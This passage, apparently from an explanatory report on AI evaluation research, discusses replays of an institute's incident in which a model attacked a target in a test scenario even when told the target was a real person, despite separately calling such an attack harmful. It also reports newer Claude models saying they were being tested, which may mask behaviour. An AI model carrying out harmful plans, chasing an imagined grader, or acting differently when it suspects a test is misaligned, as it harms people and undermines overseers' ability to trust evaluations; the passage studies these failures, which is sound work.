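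A mistaken belief that everything in the test was make-believe is not enough to explain the model's behavior. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) replayed the scenario with changes. The model attacked just as often when the institute's researchers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Like GPT-4o in Thorstad's cancer example, the model could often recognize a harmful plan, but it carried the plan out anyway.

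The replays cannot show which goal the model was pursuing. Finishing the task, satisfying a grader it imagined, or doing whatever its training had rewarded in similar exercises would all have led to the same attack. A version of Højmark and colleagues' experiment that varied the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards might distinguish some of these goals. The replays also cannot establish how common such behaviour is in ordinary use, where the safeguards are on. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but their outputs more often included statements that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognizing the test, and the institute's scenario cannot show how much.
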